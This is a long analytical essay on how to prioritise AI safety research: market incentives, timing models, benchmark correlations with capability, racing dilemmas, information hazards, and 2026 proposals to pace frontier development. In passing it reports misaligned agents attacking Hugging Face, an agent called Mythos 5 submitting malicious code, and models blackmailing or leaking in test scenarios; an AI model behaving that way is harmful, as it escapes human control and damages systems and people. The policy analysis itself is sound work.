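A company pays the full cost of its safety research but gets only part of the benefit. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion could spend $2 billion on research that reduces the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The expected benefit to the world is $10 billion, five times the cost. The company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected benefit is at most $1 billion, and its shareholders would do better without the research. If it publishes the results, its competitors can use them for free.

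Companies have commercial reasons to make AI safe, since customers dislike agents that delete their files. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare car makers with social media companies. When a car fails, people can usually trace the harm to its maker, whose reputation suffers at once. The harm from a social media feed is much harder to trace, and companies have done less about it. Catastrophic risk seems closer to the social media case, because a company gets little credit for preventing a disaster. Market pressure is therefore likely to lead companies to research frequent, visible faults but do too little research on rare, severe ones.

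A better reply is that capability research also has benefits its developers can't capture. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations, with most of the rest going to consumers. Society may therefore do too little of both kinds of research. But companies are already committing hundreds of billions of dollars to computing power, so the private rewards are clearly enough to keep capability research going, while there is no comparable reward for preventing rare disasters.

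The question is largely factual, though nobody has measured the two sets of unpaid benefits. Governments usually deal with such gaps through regulation. Carlsmith now works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity. In a later essay on restraining AI, he argues that a company taking a meaningful risk of killing everyone should have to justify its safety at least as thoroughly as nuclear operators and aircraft makers do.

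### Work that takes calendar time

With enough money, researchers can run ten eight-week trials at once, but each trial still takes eight weeks. Training a researcher or agreeing on an international standard takes years, and testing whether an agent behaves well for six months takes six months. Carlsmith argues that the time available will matter even if AI systems do most of the work on alignment. If he is right, people have to start some safety work well before they need the results.

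Bostrom's account of safety progress suggests instead that a month of delay is most valuable just after the most advanced system exists and before its general release. He assumes that earlier research makes only moderate progress because it may address the wrong systems. Once researchers have the real system, he expects weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fast progress, and then a slowdown as they run out of easier problems. In some versions of his model, it is even best to speed up development beforehand to reach the period of very rapid progress sooner.

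These phases are assumptions, but they are plausible. Investigators learned things from the 2026 attack on Hugging Face that earlier experiments with single agents could not have shown. But access to the real system isn't enough. In this case, OpenAI staff had seen an early sign of the problem weeks before the full investigation began. Before the most productive months arrive, people have to build monitoring tools and decide who will act on a warning, or they will waste some of that time. Studies of past safety work could help to show how much early research achieves compared with late research.

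### The order of inventions

Bostrom proposed in 2002 delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, a principle known as differential technological development. It doesn't require stopping any technology permanently. Suppose a dangerous technology arrives in 2030 and the defence against it in 2035, and the chance of catastrophe is 1% a year in between and zero afterwards. The total risk is about 4.9%. Bringing both dates forward by two years would leave that risk unchanged, but having the defence by 2030 would remove it.

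*Differential Technology Development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three kinds of protective technology. Safety technologies make the risky technology itself less harmful, which is what alignment training aims to do for AI. Defensive technologies, such as software that finds and repairs security flaws, limit the harm the risky technology can do to others. Substitutes, such as low-emission energy, offer similar benefits with less risk. For AI, a substitute might be a narrow system that designs medicines but can't act as a general agent. Carlsmith thinks such systems could provide some of the benefits of advanced AI, but fewer than their advocates hope.

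The principle is of little use to people who can't predict what a technology will do. For example, a program that finds security flaws protects companies that run it on their own software but threatens those that don't. Sandbrink and colleagues accept that applying the principle requires both foresight and influence over timing, and conclude only that people sometimes have both. That is enough to guide a funder choosing between two projects, but not to justify a detailed 20-year plan for the order of inventions. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, turns the principle into a model of how a company should divide its computing power.

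### Safety work that advances capability

Safety research can be hard to separate from work that makes AI more capable. In a well-known case, safety researchers helped develop the technique of training AI on human feedback, which OpenAI then used to make GPT-3 follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The models trained this way produced less toxic text, but the technique also made ChatGPT possible. If much safety research is like this, giving it priority may speed up the advances in AI that make safety research necessary.

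Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested the related worry that safety benchmarks may mostly measure capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions. Their capability score was the weighted combination of these results that best separated the models, which accounted for about 71% of the variation. For each safety benchmark, they calculated how closely its ranking of the models matched the capability ranking. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, zero means they are unrelated, and a negative correlation means more capable models tended to be less safe.

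| What a high score on the benchmark means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Treating social groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Resisting prompts that people wrote to get around refusals | −31.4% |
| Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
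| Lacking knowledge relevant to biological weapons | −87.5% |

The general-ability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so the first three benchmarks add little to an ordinary test of capability. Ren and colleagues concluded that about half the safety benchmarks were like this. A company could raise its scores on them just by training a larger model, and then advertise the result as progress on safety.

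The study compared finished models and did not examine how safety research affects capability, or the reverse, so it doesn't show that safety research causes gains in capability. It is more useful for deciding which safety research to support. Ordinary progress alone will probably improve scores in the first three rows, but it won't fix the problems in the last three and may make them worse. Ren and colleagues therefore advise safety researchers to concentrate on problems that will remain as models grow.

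Later work supports the general point but suggests that individual figures are fragile. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks for agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one benchmark, a model reads records of agents' actions and judges which are unsafe. Models with more general knowledge did better on it overall (a correlation of 0.71), but they were hardly better at recognising harmless records (0.16). The second correlation had been 0.85 when the team had tested only nine models. A model that called every record unsafe would have beaten five of the 21 models tested on the benchmark's main score.

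In the same study, models with more general knowledge did better at ordinary customer service tasks but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, concludes that safety training reduced agents' vulnerability more than general progress would predict. Some work can therefore improve safety without depending on greater capability. The dispute is factual, and researchers can test each method by measuring safety and capability before and after applying it.

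Safety research could also backfire without making AI more capable. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Damon Binder, 2021) points out that self-interested developers may accept a larger risk than would be best for humanity. Suppose a developer will launch once the risk falls to 10%, while humanity would do better to wait for 2%. Research that cuts the risk from 20% to 10% then causes the developer to launch sooner than it otherwise would have. But if the developer was going to launch at 20% anyway, the same research halves the risk. In a close race, the second case seems more likely.

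### Lives lost to delay

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He considers only the interests of people alive now. He assumes they would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence, and another 1,400 if it goes well, because they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching it immediately would then increase their life expectancy if the chance *x* that it kills everyone is below about 97%, the point at which (1 − *x*) × 1,400 = 40.

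That calculation offers only a choice between now and never. In his next model, safety research gradually reduces the risk while people continue to die of other causes. The best time to wait is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

where *p* is the initial risk, *r* is the rate at which research reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the formula gives a negative number, it is best to launch immediately. It produces these results:

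| Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait if the risk starts at 20% | Best wait if it starts at 50% | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 20% or 50% |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

The longest wait makes sense when safety research progresses steadily but moderately. If it makes almost no progress, waiting doesn't help, and if it progresses very quickly, a short wait is enough.

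The table supports safety research more than it undermines it. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 50% a year instead of 10%, the best wait is more than five years shorter and the risk at launch is 3.4% instead of 19%. People who want the benefits soon therefore have a strong reason to fund such research generously. Bostrom argues only against long delays, and he favours a short pause once the most advanced systems exist.

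Even so, many people would refuse a 19% chance of extinction. One reason is that the calculation gives no weight to people not yet born, an omission Carlsmith calls morally glaring. He weighs the benefit of delay against a yearly death rate of about 0.75% for individuals and a 0.1% yearly chance that something other than AI destroys civilisation. On those figures, delay is worth it if it reduces the risk from AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point a year, depending on how much weight future generations get. He thinks safety research could easily reduce the risk that much for several years, though perhaps not for decades.

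The result also depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk in the first calculation would fall from 97% to 33%. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the acceleration he finds in the paper abhorrent. Others worried that people would quote the surgery comparison and ignore the assumptions. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that he would not endorse this moral viewpoint all things considered, but that it could be part of a more complex one.

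Whether to put safety research first depends heavily on an empirical question, how quickly that research reduces the risk. This is true whether we count only existing people or future people too, which is a question of values.

### Careful developers and careless rivals

If a careful developer slows down alone, a less careful one may build advanced AI first. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported in July 2026 that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international way to slow development, acknowledging that competition prevented any company from doing so alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced.

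Carlsmith argues that AI may not be a prisoner's dilemma, because winning is worth little to someone who dies. He imagines two countries. The chance of extinction is 50% if the first country rushes and wins, 60% if its rival wins, and 10% if neither rushes. Suppose the first country values a world that it leads at 100, one that its rival leads at 40, a shared one at 70, and extinction at zero. If both rush, each is equally likely to win.

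| Expected value for the first country | The rival holds back | The rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 63 | 16 |
| It rushes | 50 | 33 |

The first country does best by copying its rival. If each side trusts the other to hold back, neither has a reason to rush. But this result depends on the invented values. If the country saw no value in a world led by its rival, and valued a shared world at 50, then even when the rival held back, holding back would be worth 45 and rushing 50. Fear of a rival can therefore start a race that would not happen if the country feared only AI.

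Carlsmith acknowledges that a rival that doesn't believe in the danger may rush anyway. Secret projects could also undermine a pause. He cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years. A newer estimate, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025), is that the computing power needed falls about sixfold a year, which would shorten the time to about 15 months. A pause would probably slow this progress by limiting experiments, but stopping it completely might take surveillance intrusive enough to be dangerous in itself. Carlsmith also worries that enforcement could concentrate power in one country, or that democracies could lose their lead to authoritarian states.

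These are good reasons to doubt that a long pause would work, but weaker reasons against safety research, since a developer loses its lead by doing that research only if it takes people or computing power from capability research. Developers can also share many of their safety findings with rivals, which reduces the danger whoever wins. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a summary of the philosopher's views, adds that an agreement between the United States and China may become more plausible as the danger becomes visible in existing systems. The disagreement is partly about facts, such as what rivals would do and whether anyone could check, and partly about values, such as how much worse a world led by the rival would be.

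### Speculative risks and resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor go further than the other critics and argue that catastrophic misalignment is too speculative to guide policy. They call a risk speculative when the true risk may be zero and further research could reveal whether it is. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave an asteroid called YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements later resolved the uncertainty.

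"AI as Normal Technology", by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that organisations will give AI control over important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones. If a robot told to fetch paper clips as quickly as possible stole them, its owner would switch it off long before it ran a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception by AI as an engineering problem. They also argue that a model often can't tell whether a request is harmful, since a persuasive email could be marketing or fraud, so the main defences should be elsewhere, such as in email filters, secure software and checks on people who buy dangerous biological materials.

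They call this approach resilience and contrast it with nonproliferation, which tries to keep powerful AI in few hands. Nonproliferation might help against a rebellious superintelligence, but it would concentrate power and make ordinary abuses worse. They develop the case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). Stephen Downes, who disagrees with the paper, quotes its three objections to extraordinary interventions: they restrict activity because of harms that have not happened, limit the freedom of people who are not directly responsible, and bypass the normal processes of government.

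The best reply is that, by their own definition, research can reveal whether a speculative risk is real, so such a risk calls for research. Astronomers kept measuring the asteroid YR4 even though its true chance of impact might have been zero. The argument therefore counts against drastic restrictions based on weak evidence, but it supports studying the pathways to catastrophic harm.

The incidents of 2026 support both sides. Agents reached real targets during tests, before anyone had decided to trust them with that access, which weakens the claim that AI will have to earn trust before it can do serious damage. But ordinary defences also worked much as Narayanan and Kapoor would hope. Hugging Face shut the agents out, and an open-source maintainer rejected the malicious code that Mythos 5 had submitted.

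Other critics dispute the argument's assumptions about AI. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, rejects six of the essay's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. It still agrees that holding back defensive uses of AI would be a mistake.

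Much of a resilience programme would be useful whichever side is right, because better cybersecurity protects against both criminals and misaligned agents. The sides conflict over measures such as releasing powerful models for anyone to download. Narayanan and Kapoor favour openness because it spreads power, but concede that it could release a superintelligence that nobody controls. How fast AI will become powerful is a factual question, but until someone can answer it, people will disagree about whether to prepare for the most likely future or the most dangerous one.

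### Whether catastrophe distracts from present harms

Another objection is that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and fake pornography. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar* quotes and criticises their editorial. This objection holds only if attention is limited and dramatic future risks take it from less dramatic present ones.

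*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people. The first and third were in the United States, and the second was split equally between the United States and Britain. One group read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about its immediate harms, a third about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated various harms. If the objection were right, people who read about catastrophe would have been less concerned about present harms than the control group.

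The catastrophe headlines increased people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Belief that AI could cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the increase in the third was not significant after adjustment for the number of tests. People thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whatever they had read.

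In the second experiment, however, the catastrophe headlines reduced the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after adjustment. In the third, perceived impact rose by a non-significant 0.11 points. The third experiment deserves more weight because it had 4,800 participants instead of 3,000, and each rated every harm instead of one chosen at random from each category.

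The experiments are good evidence against a simple trade-off between concern about catastrophe and concern about present harms. But participants read a few headlines once, and none was deciding how to divide a research budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the effect on funding, expertise and institutional agendas is still an open question. Institutions have limits that a person's concern does not. Anthropic, for example, deliberately keeps its list of catastrophic threats short. Nobody appears to have shown how much research on present harms would exist if fewer people worked on catastrophe.

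Warnings of extinction may also be a poor way to win public support. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern about AI rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships and mental health. Talk of catastrophe mostly doesn't seem to distract the public, but facts alone can't settle how to divide a fixed budget between people suffering now and a possible disaster later, because that is partly a question of values.

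### Research that could help attackers

Research on pathways to catastrophic harm can itself be dangerous. A good threat model identifies the hardest step in an attack, which helps defenders decide where to put a safeguard but also helps attackers decide what to work on. A detailed test of dangerous knowledge could serve as a study guide. In 2011, Bostrom coined the term "information hazards" for risks that come from spreading true information. Even a short announcement may help an attacker by revealing that something is possible. Anthropic and OpenAI named no algorithms when they announced weaknesses in cryptography, but people now know that there are weaknesses to find.

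Researchers reply that they can restrict what they publish. They may report a conclusion without the method, as the two companies did, or share the details only with governments and vetted specialists. They may also study harmless substitutes. For example, the weapons-knowledge benchmark that Ren and colleagues used contains questions about related knowledge, and its creators removed sensitive items before releasing it. In computer security, researchers often give a software maker about 90 days to fix a flaw before describing it publicly.

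Giving a software maker 90 days' notice before publishing a flaw works because the maker can issue a repair. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe warn in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) that AI researchers can't assume openness will favour defenders in the same way. For a new biological virus, there is no equivalent repair that can be sent to the whole population, so delaying publication by 90 days might make little difference.

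Restricting details is also hard in practice. In December 2011, an American advisory board recommended that two research groups leave out key details of experiments that made H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets. The board reversed its advice in March 2012 after reviewing revised versions of the papers, and journals published both in full later that year. One difficulty was that governments had no workable way to give the details only to the scientists who needed them.

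Secrecy also harms safety, because outsiders can't correct a study they can't read. Anthropic said it redacted METR's evidence because the evidence could help other developers. That reason may be sound, but a company with something embarrassing to hide could also use it. Carlsmith notes that sharing safety findings can also reveal valuable methods to rivals. Independent reviewers with full access can reduce these problems, provided the company can't choose what they report.

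Most of the remaining disagreement is about how soon attackers would discover a detail anyway and how much defenders could do with it, both of which vary from case to case. When nobody knows, there is a good argument for withholding the detail at first, because a researcher can publish it later but can't withdraw it once others have read it.

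## Proposals to move compute and time to safety research

Giving safety research more priority means taking resources from other work. Some proposals would reserve a minimum share of a developer's budget or computing power for safety. Others would limit capability research, or slow it so that safety researchers have time to catch up.

### A fixed share for safety

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. No law or agreement since then appears to require a particular share. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set no minimum, and the best-known company pledge, OpenAI's promise to devote 20% of its compute to safety research, dates from 2023.

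Developers rarely publish the share of their compute that goes to safety research. Gan cites one figure from Anthropic, which used about 6% of its research compute for safety work in one week of 2026. If that week was typical, Anthropic would have to increase that share more than fivefold to reach a third.

A minimum share is easy to explain, and an auditor could check it. But "ethical use" covers plenty of work that has little to do with catastrophe, so a company could reach a third without studying any of the ways AI could cause mass harm. A minimum also does little to limit capability research at a fast-growing company. If all of Anthropic's compute went to either safety or capability research, raising the safety share from 6% to a third would cut the capability share from 94% to 67%. If the company's compute then doubled every six months, as its spending on compute did in the year to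 mid-2026, capability research would regain its old amount of compute within three months.

### Who gives up the compute

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, published a model in November 2026 for deciding where extra compute for safety should come from. In the model, a developer starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. The model covers the period between AI that can automate coding and AI that outperforms the top experts, which lasts 18 months if these shares stay the same.

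The pace of capability research depends on the square root of its compute:

pace = φ × √(*x* × *K*),

where *K* is the developer's total compute, *x* is the share that goes to capability research, and φ is how productive the current model makes that research. Halving the share cuts the pace to √0.5, or about 71%. By the same rule, the cut from 94% to 67% in the Anthropic example would at first leave the pace at 84%. Delays are smaller than these figures suggest because total compute doubles every six months. Halving the capability share throughout the period delays its end by 4.1 months.

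Gan divides the danger, which is a permanent loss of human control, into two kinds of hazard. State risk builds up with every month that a model of a given capability is in use, because the model has repeated opportunities to do harm. Step risk comes with each gain in capability, however slowly it happens, because training a stronger model is dangerous in itself. The chance of catastrophe in any month is

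(*h* + *k* × pace) × e^(−*S*),

where *h* is state risk, *k* is step risk per unit of capability gained, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both. Slower progress means more months of state risk and the same total step risk, so it helps only if safety researchers learn enough in the extra time.

Safety knowledge also has diminishing returns to compute. Half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, such as what the developer learns from watching models in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute, so nearly tripling that share, from 5% to 14.8%, speeds up learning by only 36%.

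In the main comparison, a regulator can take away up to 11.5% of the value customers would have received during the 18 months, or about two months' worth. If customers give up the compute and safety researchers use relatively more of it early on, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if it starts lower. In both cases the total hazard roughly halves. Early work helps more because it protects against all the danger still to come. This plan doesn't slow capability research. The best plan Gan tested that also slowed it did less than one percentage point better.

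The starting risks are assumed rather than estimated. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and the 25% is a lower alternative. Gan also uses the group's judgement that suitable safeguards would cut the 75% to 40%, treats that cut as the effect of a 12-month pause, and calculates from it how productive safety research must be. Much of the improvement therefore comes from assuming that safety research works well. If it were only a tenth as productive, slowing capability research would by itself increase the danger, because the added risk from longer exposure would outweigh the benefit of the extra learning. The main version also assumes that the danger ends after the 18 months and that lessons from weaker models remain just as useful for stronger ones.

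Whether compute for safety research should come from customers or capability research depends on how much compute customers could use once capability research no longer needs its share. Slowing capability research delays the date when customers can have its chips. If customers could then use 95% of all compute, they would lose more from the delay than from giving up compute now, so the compute should come from them. If they could use no more than their original 45%, they would lose little from the delay, and capability research should give up compute as well. The answer changes when the share customers could use is about 63.5%.

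The result also changes if capability research starts with more than about 64% of the compute, because a cut then delays progress less. Anthropic's 2026 accounts show that at least 73% of its compute spending goes to something other than serving paying customers. Gan concludes from those accounts that Anthropic would give up less by taking the compute from capability research, though some of that 73% may go to free users and other internal work.

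Gan also finds that a developer loses little by committing to fixed shares before anyone knows how productive safety research will be, unless safety work also advances capability. This partly supports simple rules such as a minimum share of a third. But the exception matters in practice, because safety research on training with human feedback also advanced capability.

### A cap on capability research

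In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, written for the AI Futures Project, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting capability research directly. They illustrate their plan with rounded figures for an imaginary company.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Filters and monitors against misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
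| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Under this proposal, most of the compute taken from capability research goes to customers, whereas Gan's main plan takes compute from customers. Safety research gets only seven more percentage points of compute, so the proposal is mainly a way to gain time. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a period of extremely fast progress driven by AI doing AI research) by about a year. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover and would use it to set up something more durable.

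A cap needs reliable records, so under the proposal a company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it and for how many hours. It would then sort the jobs into capability work and everything else, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to check. Work that advances both safety and capability would count as capability work.

Westover and Sheffield define capability work for the same purpose, and they treat activities that need little compute as negligible. This keeps the accounting manageable, but it leaves out small experiments that can lead to more efficient ways of training.

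### The staff letter

Pacing means slowing capability gains, without stopping them, so that safety work can keep up. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes Daniel Eth, who compares a pause to stepping on a car's brakes and pacing to not attaching a giant rocket engine to the car.

The term spread with a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which employees of leading AI companies published on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. They wrote that companies and countries faced competitive pressure not to slow down alone and lacked the tools to slow down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask anyone to slow down immediately.

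akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list from the first day, has 1,134 signatories, of whom 267 were anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The total had risen to 1,324 when the programmer Simon Willison wrote about the letter. The signatories included Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped to shape its wording, according to Axios.

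Most employees did not sign the letter. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes an estimate, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that 9.8% of employees signed at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google. The letter is better evidence of what some senior researchers think than of opinion across the companies. Mowshowitz argues that its cautious wording was a strength, because people could sign without agreeing on how great the danger was or whether it was time to act.

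Nate Soares, who had criticised Carlsmith's low estimate of the risk, thought the letter was too mild. In his view, experts disagree about whether AI has a 2% to 20% chance of destroying civilisation or one above 90%, and officials would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed about its safety in that way. He also objected that "emerging risks" could mean anything from today's security failures to human extinction. The ambiguity probably helped the letter attract signatures, but it also makes a signature weak evidence of support for any particular policy.

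### From three steps to five principles

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for a slowdown. His reasons were that progress had sped up sharply since the summer as AI helped to build its successors, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what misaligned agents might do together. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet's computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is his own forecast, and the Hugging Face attack did very little economic damage.

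He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or cyberattacks. Researchers can learn far more from current models, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This resembles Bostrom's argument that delay is most valuable once researchers have the real system to study.

His plan has three steps, which need not happen in order:

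1. Each company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments and help assess its models and training.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments because some agreements between competitors may be legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

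Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its competitors. In November, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for a US law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Lifland (2026) quotes much of the detail in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*.

| Principle | What it would involve |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | A company assesses the risks whenever it starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, and makes serious incidents public |
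| Testing and auditing | Government agencies, or organisations they license, test frontier models |
| Embedded evaluators | Every frontier company gives outside evaluators access much like an employee's |
| Speed limit | A company waits 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones |
| Pacing | The government can stop companies from training or deploying models above certain capability levels if safety has not kept up |

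The speed limit targets what Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without human involvement. He doesn't want to ban every use of AI in AI research, since companies have used models for years for routine jobs such as writing code that filters data. A waiting period is a compromise that gives people time to study a model before it helps build the next one, without requiring anyone to decide exactly how much automation is too much.

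Lifland supports the first three principles and likes the waiting period, but prefers capping research compute to judging whether particular models are safe enough. Lifland argues that the science of assessing risk is still too poor to prevent disputes over those judgments. METR's doubts about Anthropic's risk report support this argument. A cap would avoid these disputes, but officials would have to decide which work counts as capability research.

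### OpenAI's limits and how to measure them

On 30 November, the day Amodei's second essay appeared, Altman and Greg Brockman published their own proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and would require a developer to show that its safeguards are adequate before passing each new capability threshold.

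Their suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model has a perplexity of eight, its prediction of the next piece of text is as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely options. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss, and lower values are better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Companies would not pass a limit until they had reached a particular milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI.

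Loss has one clear advantage over training compute, the measure in California's and New York's laws, because it reflects gains in training efficiency, which compute doesn't. A METR employee makes this point in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), but isn't sure that perplexity is exactly the right measure. Pachocki also published OpenAI's figures, even though they show competitors where the company stands.

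Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's figures and offering to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit. Loss measures a model after the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. It doesn't cover the reinforcement learning that follows, which teaches the model to solve science problems and write code. A limit on loss would therefore miss much of what makes models capable. It would also be easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

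That is a strong argument against using loss alone, but a weaker one against Pachocki's proposal, which includes other measurements. It is harder to decide when safeguards are good enough to justify the next step, because there is no comparable number for how well people understand a model. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This criticism is fair if each company decides for itself when it may pass a limit, but much less fair if an outside body decides.

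### What companies have done so far

Anthropic delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the company wanted better alignment and security for the model's weights (the numbers someone would need to steal to copy it), and that no incident had prompted the delay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, also reports paused launches and an experimental 14-day wait before the company uses each new frontier model for capability research. According to Axios, Altman had said in July that the attack on Hugging Face forced OpenAI to pause its own model training.

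The AI Futures Project estimated how much such measures would slow progress. The last row below is Larsen and Dean's rough estimate, and the others are medians from the group's forecasting model, which have wide uncertainty.

| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining, while other research continues | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | AI that fully automates AI research | 2 weeks |
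| | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 4 weeks |
| 60-to-90-day wait for every new model | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 months |
| | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 15% cap on capability compute | Intelligence explosion | About a year |

The six-week delay has little effect because researchers can keep improving their methods during it and use those improvements in the next training run. A waiting period has more effect because it repeatedly keeps the best model out of research. Lifland thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay. The figures for the waiting periods are for a company that applies them throughout the period of rapid progress, but Anthropic has adopted its 14-day wait only as an experiment.

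Two or three days is a poor measure of what Anthropic gave up or gained. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The pause was mainly meant to improve security and alignment, and it could do that even if it hardly changed the date when dangerous capabilities arrive. But outsiders can't easily tell how much the pause changed the company's plans. In a discussion of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one commenter asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and moved its compute to later stages, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that Amodei had made the promise so publicly that an employee would probably expose it if it were fake.

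### Pace, pause or carry on

Amodei wants to pace AI development without stopping it. He considers a pause infeasible and undesirable because he thinks AI will bring great benefits, authoritarian states might build it first, and people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely.

Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. The AI Futures Project thinks making the risk very small will take many years, and AI help with safety research won't reduce this to a year or two. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, Lifland would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China.

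Other people oppose slowing down, for different reasons. Some doubt the danger. In Scientific American, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa says of Anthropic's warnings about self-improving AI that he doesn't "really see the cause for concern". Mark Riedl, a computing professor, accuses the big companies of joining a "hype train". METR's later estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed weakens this objection, though it doesn't show that the acceleration will end in catastrophe. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, takes the prospect of extremely fast self-improvement seriously but argues that the race can't slow down. A lot of money is also at stake, since about 40% of the value of the US stock market depends on expectations about AI, according to Axios.

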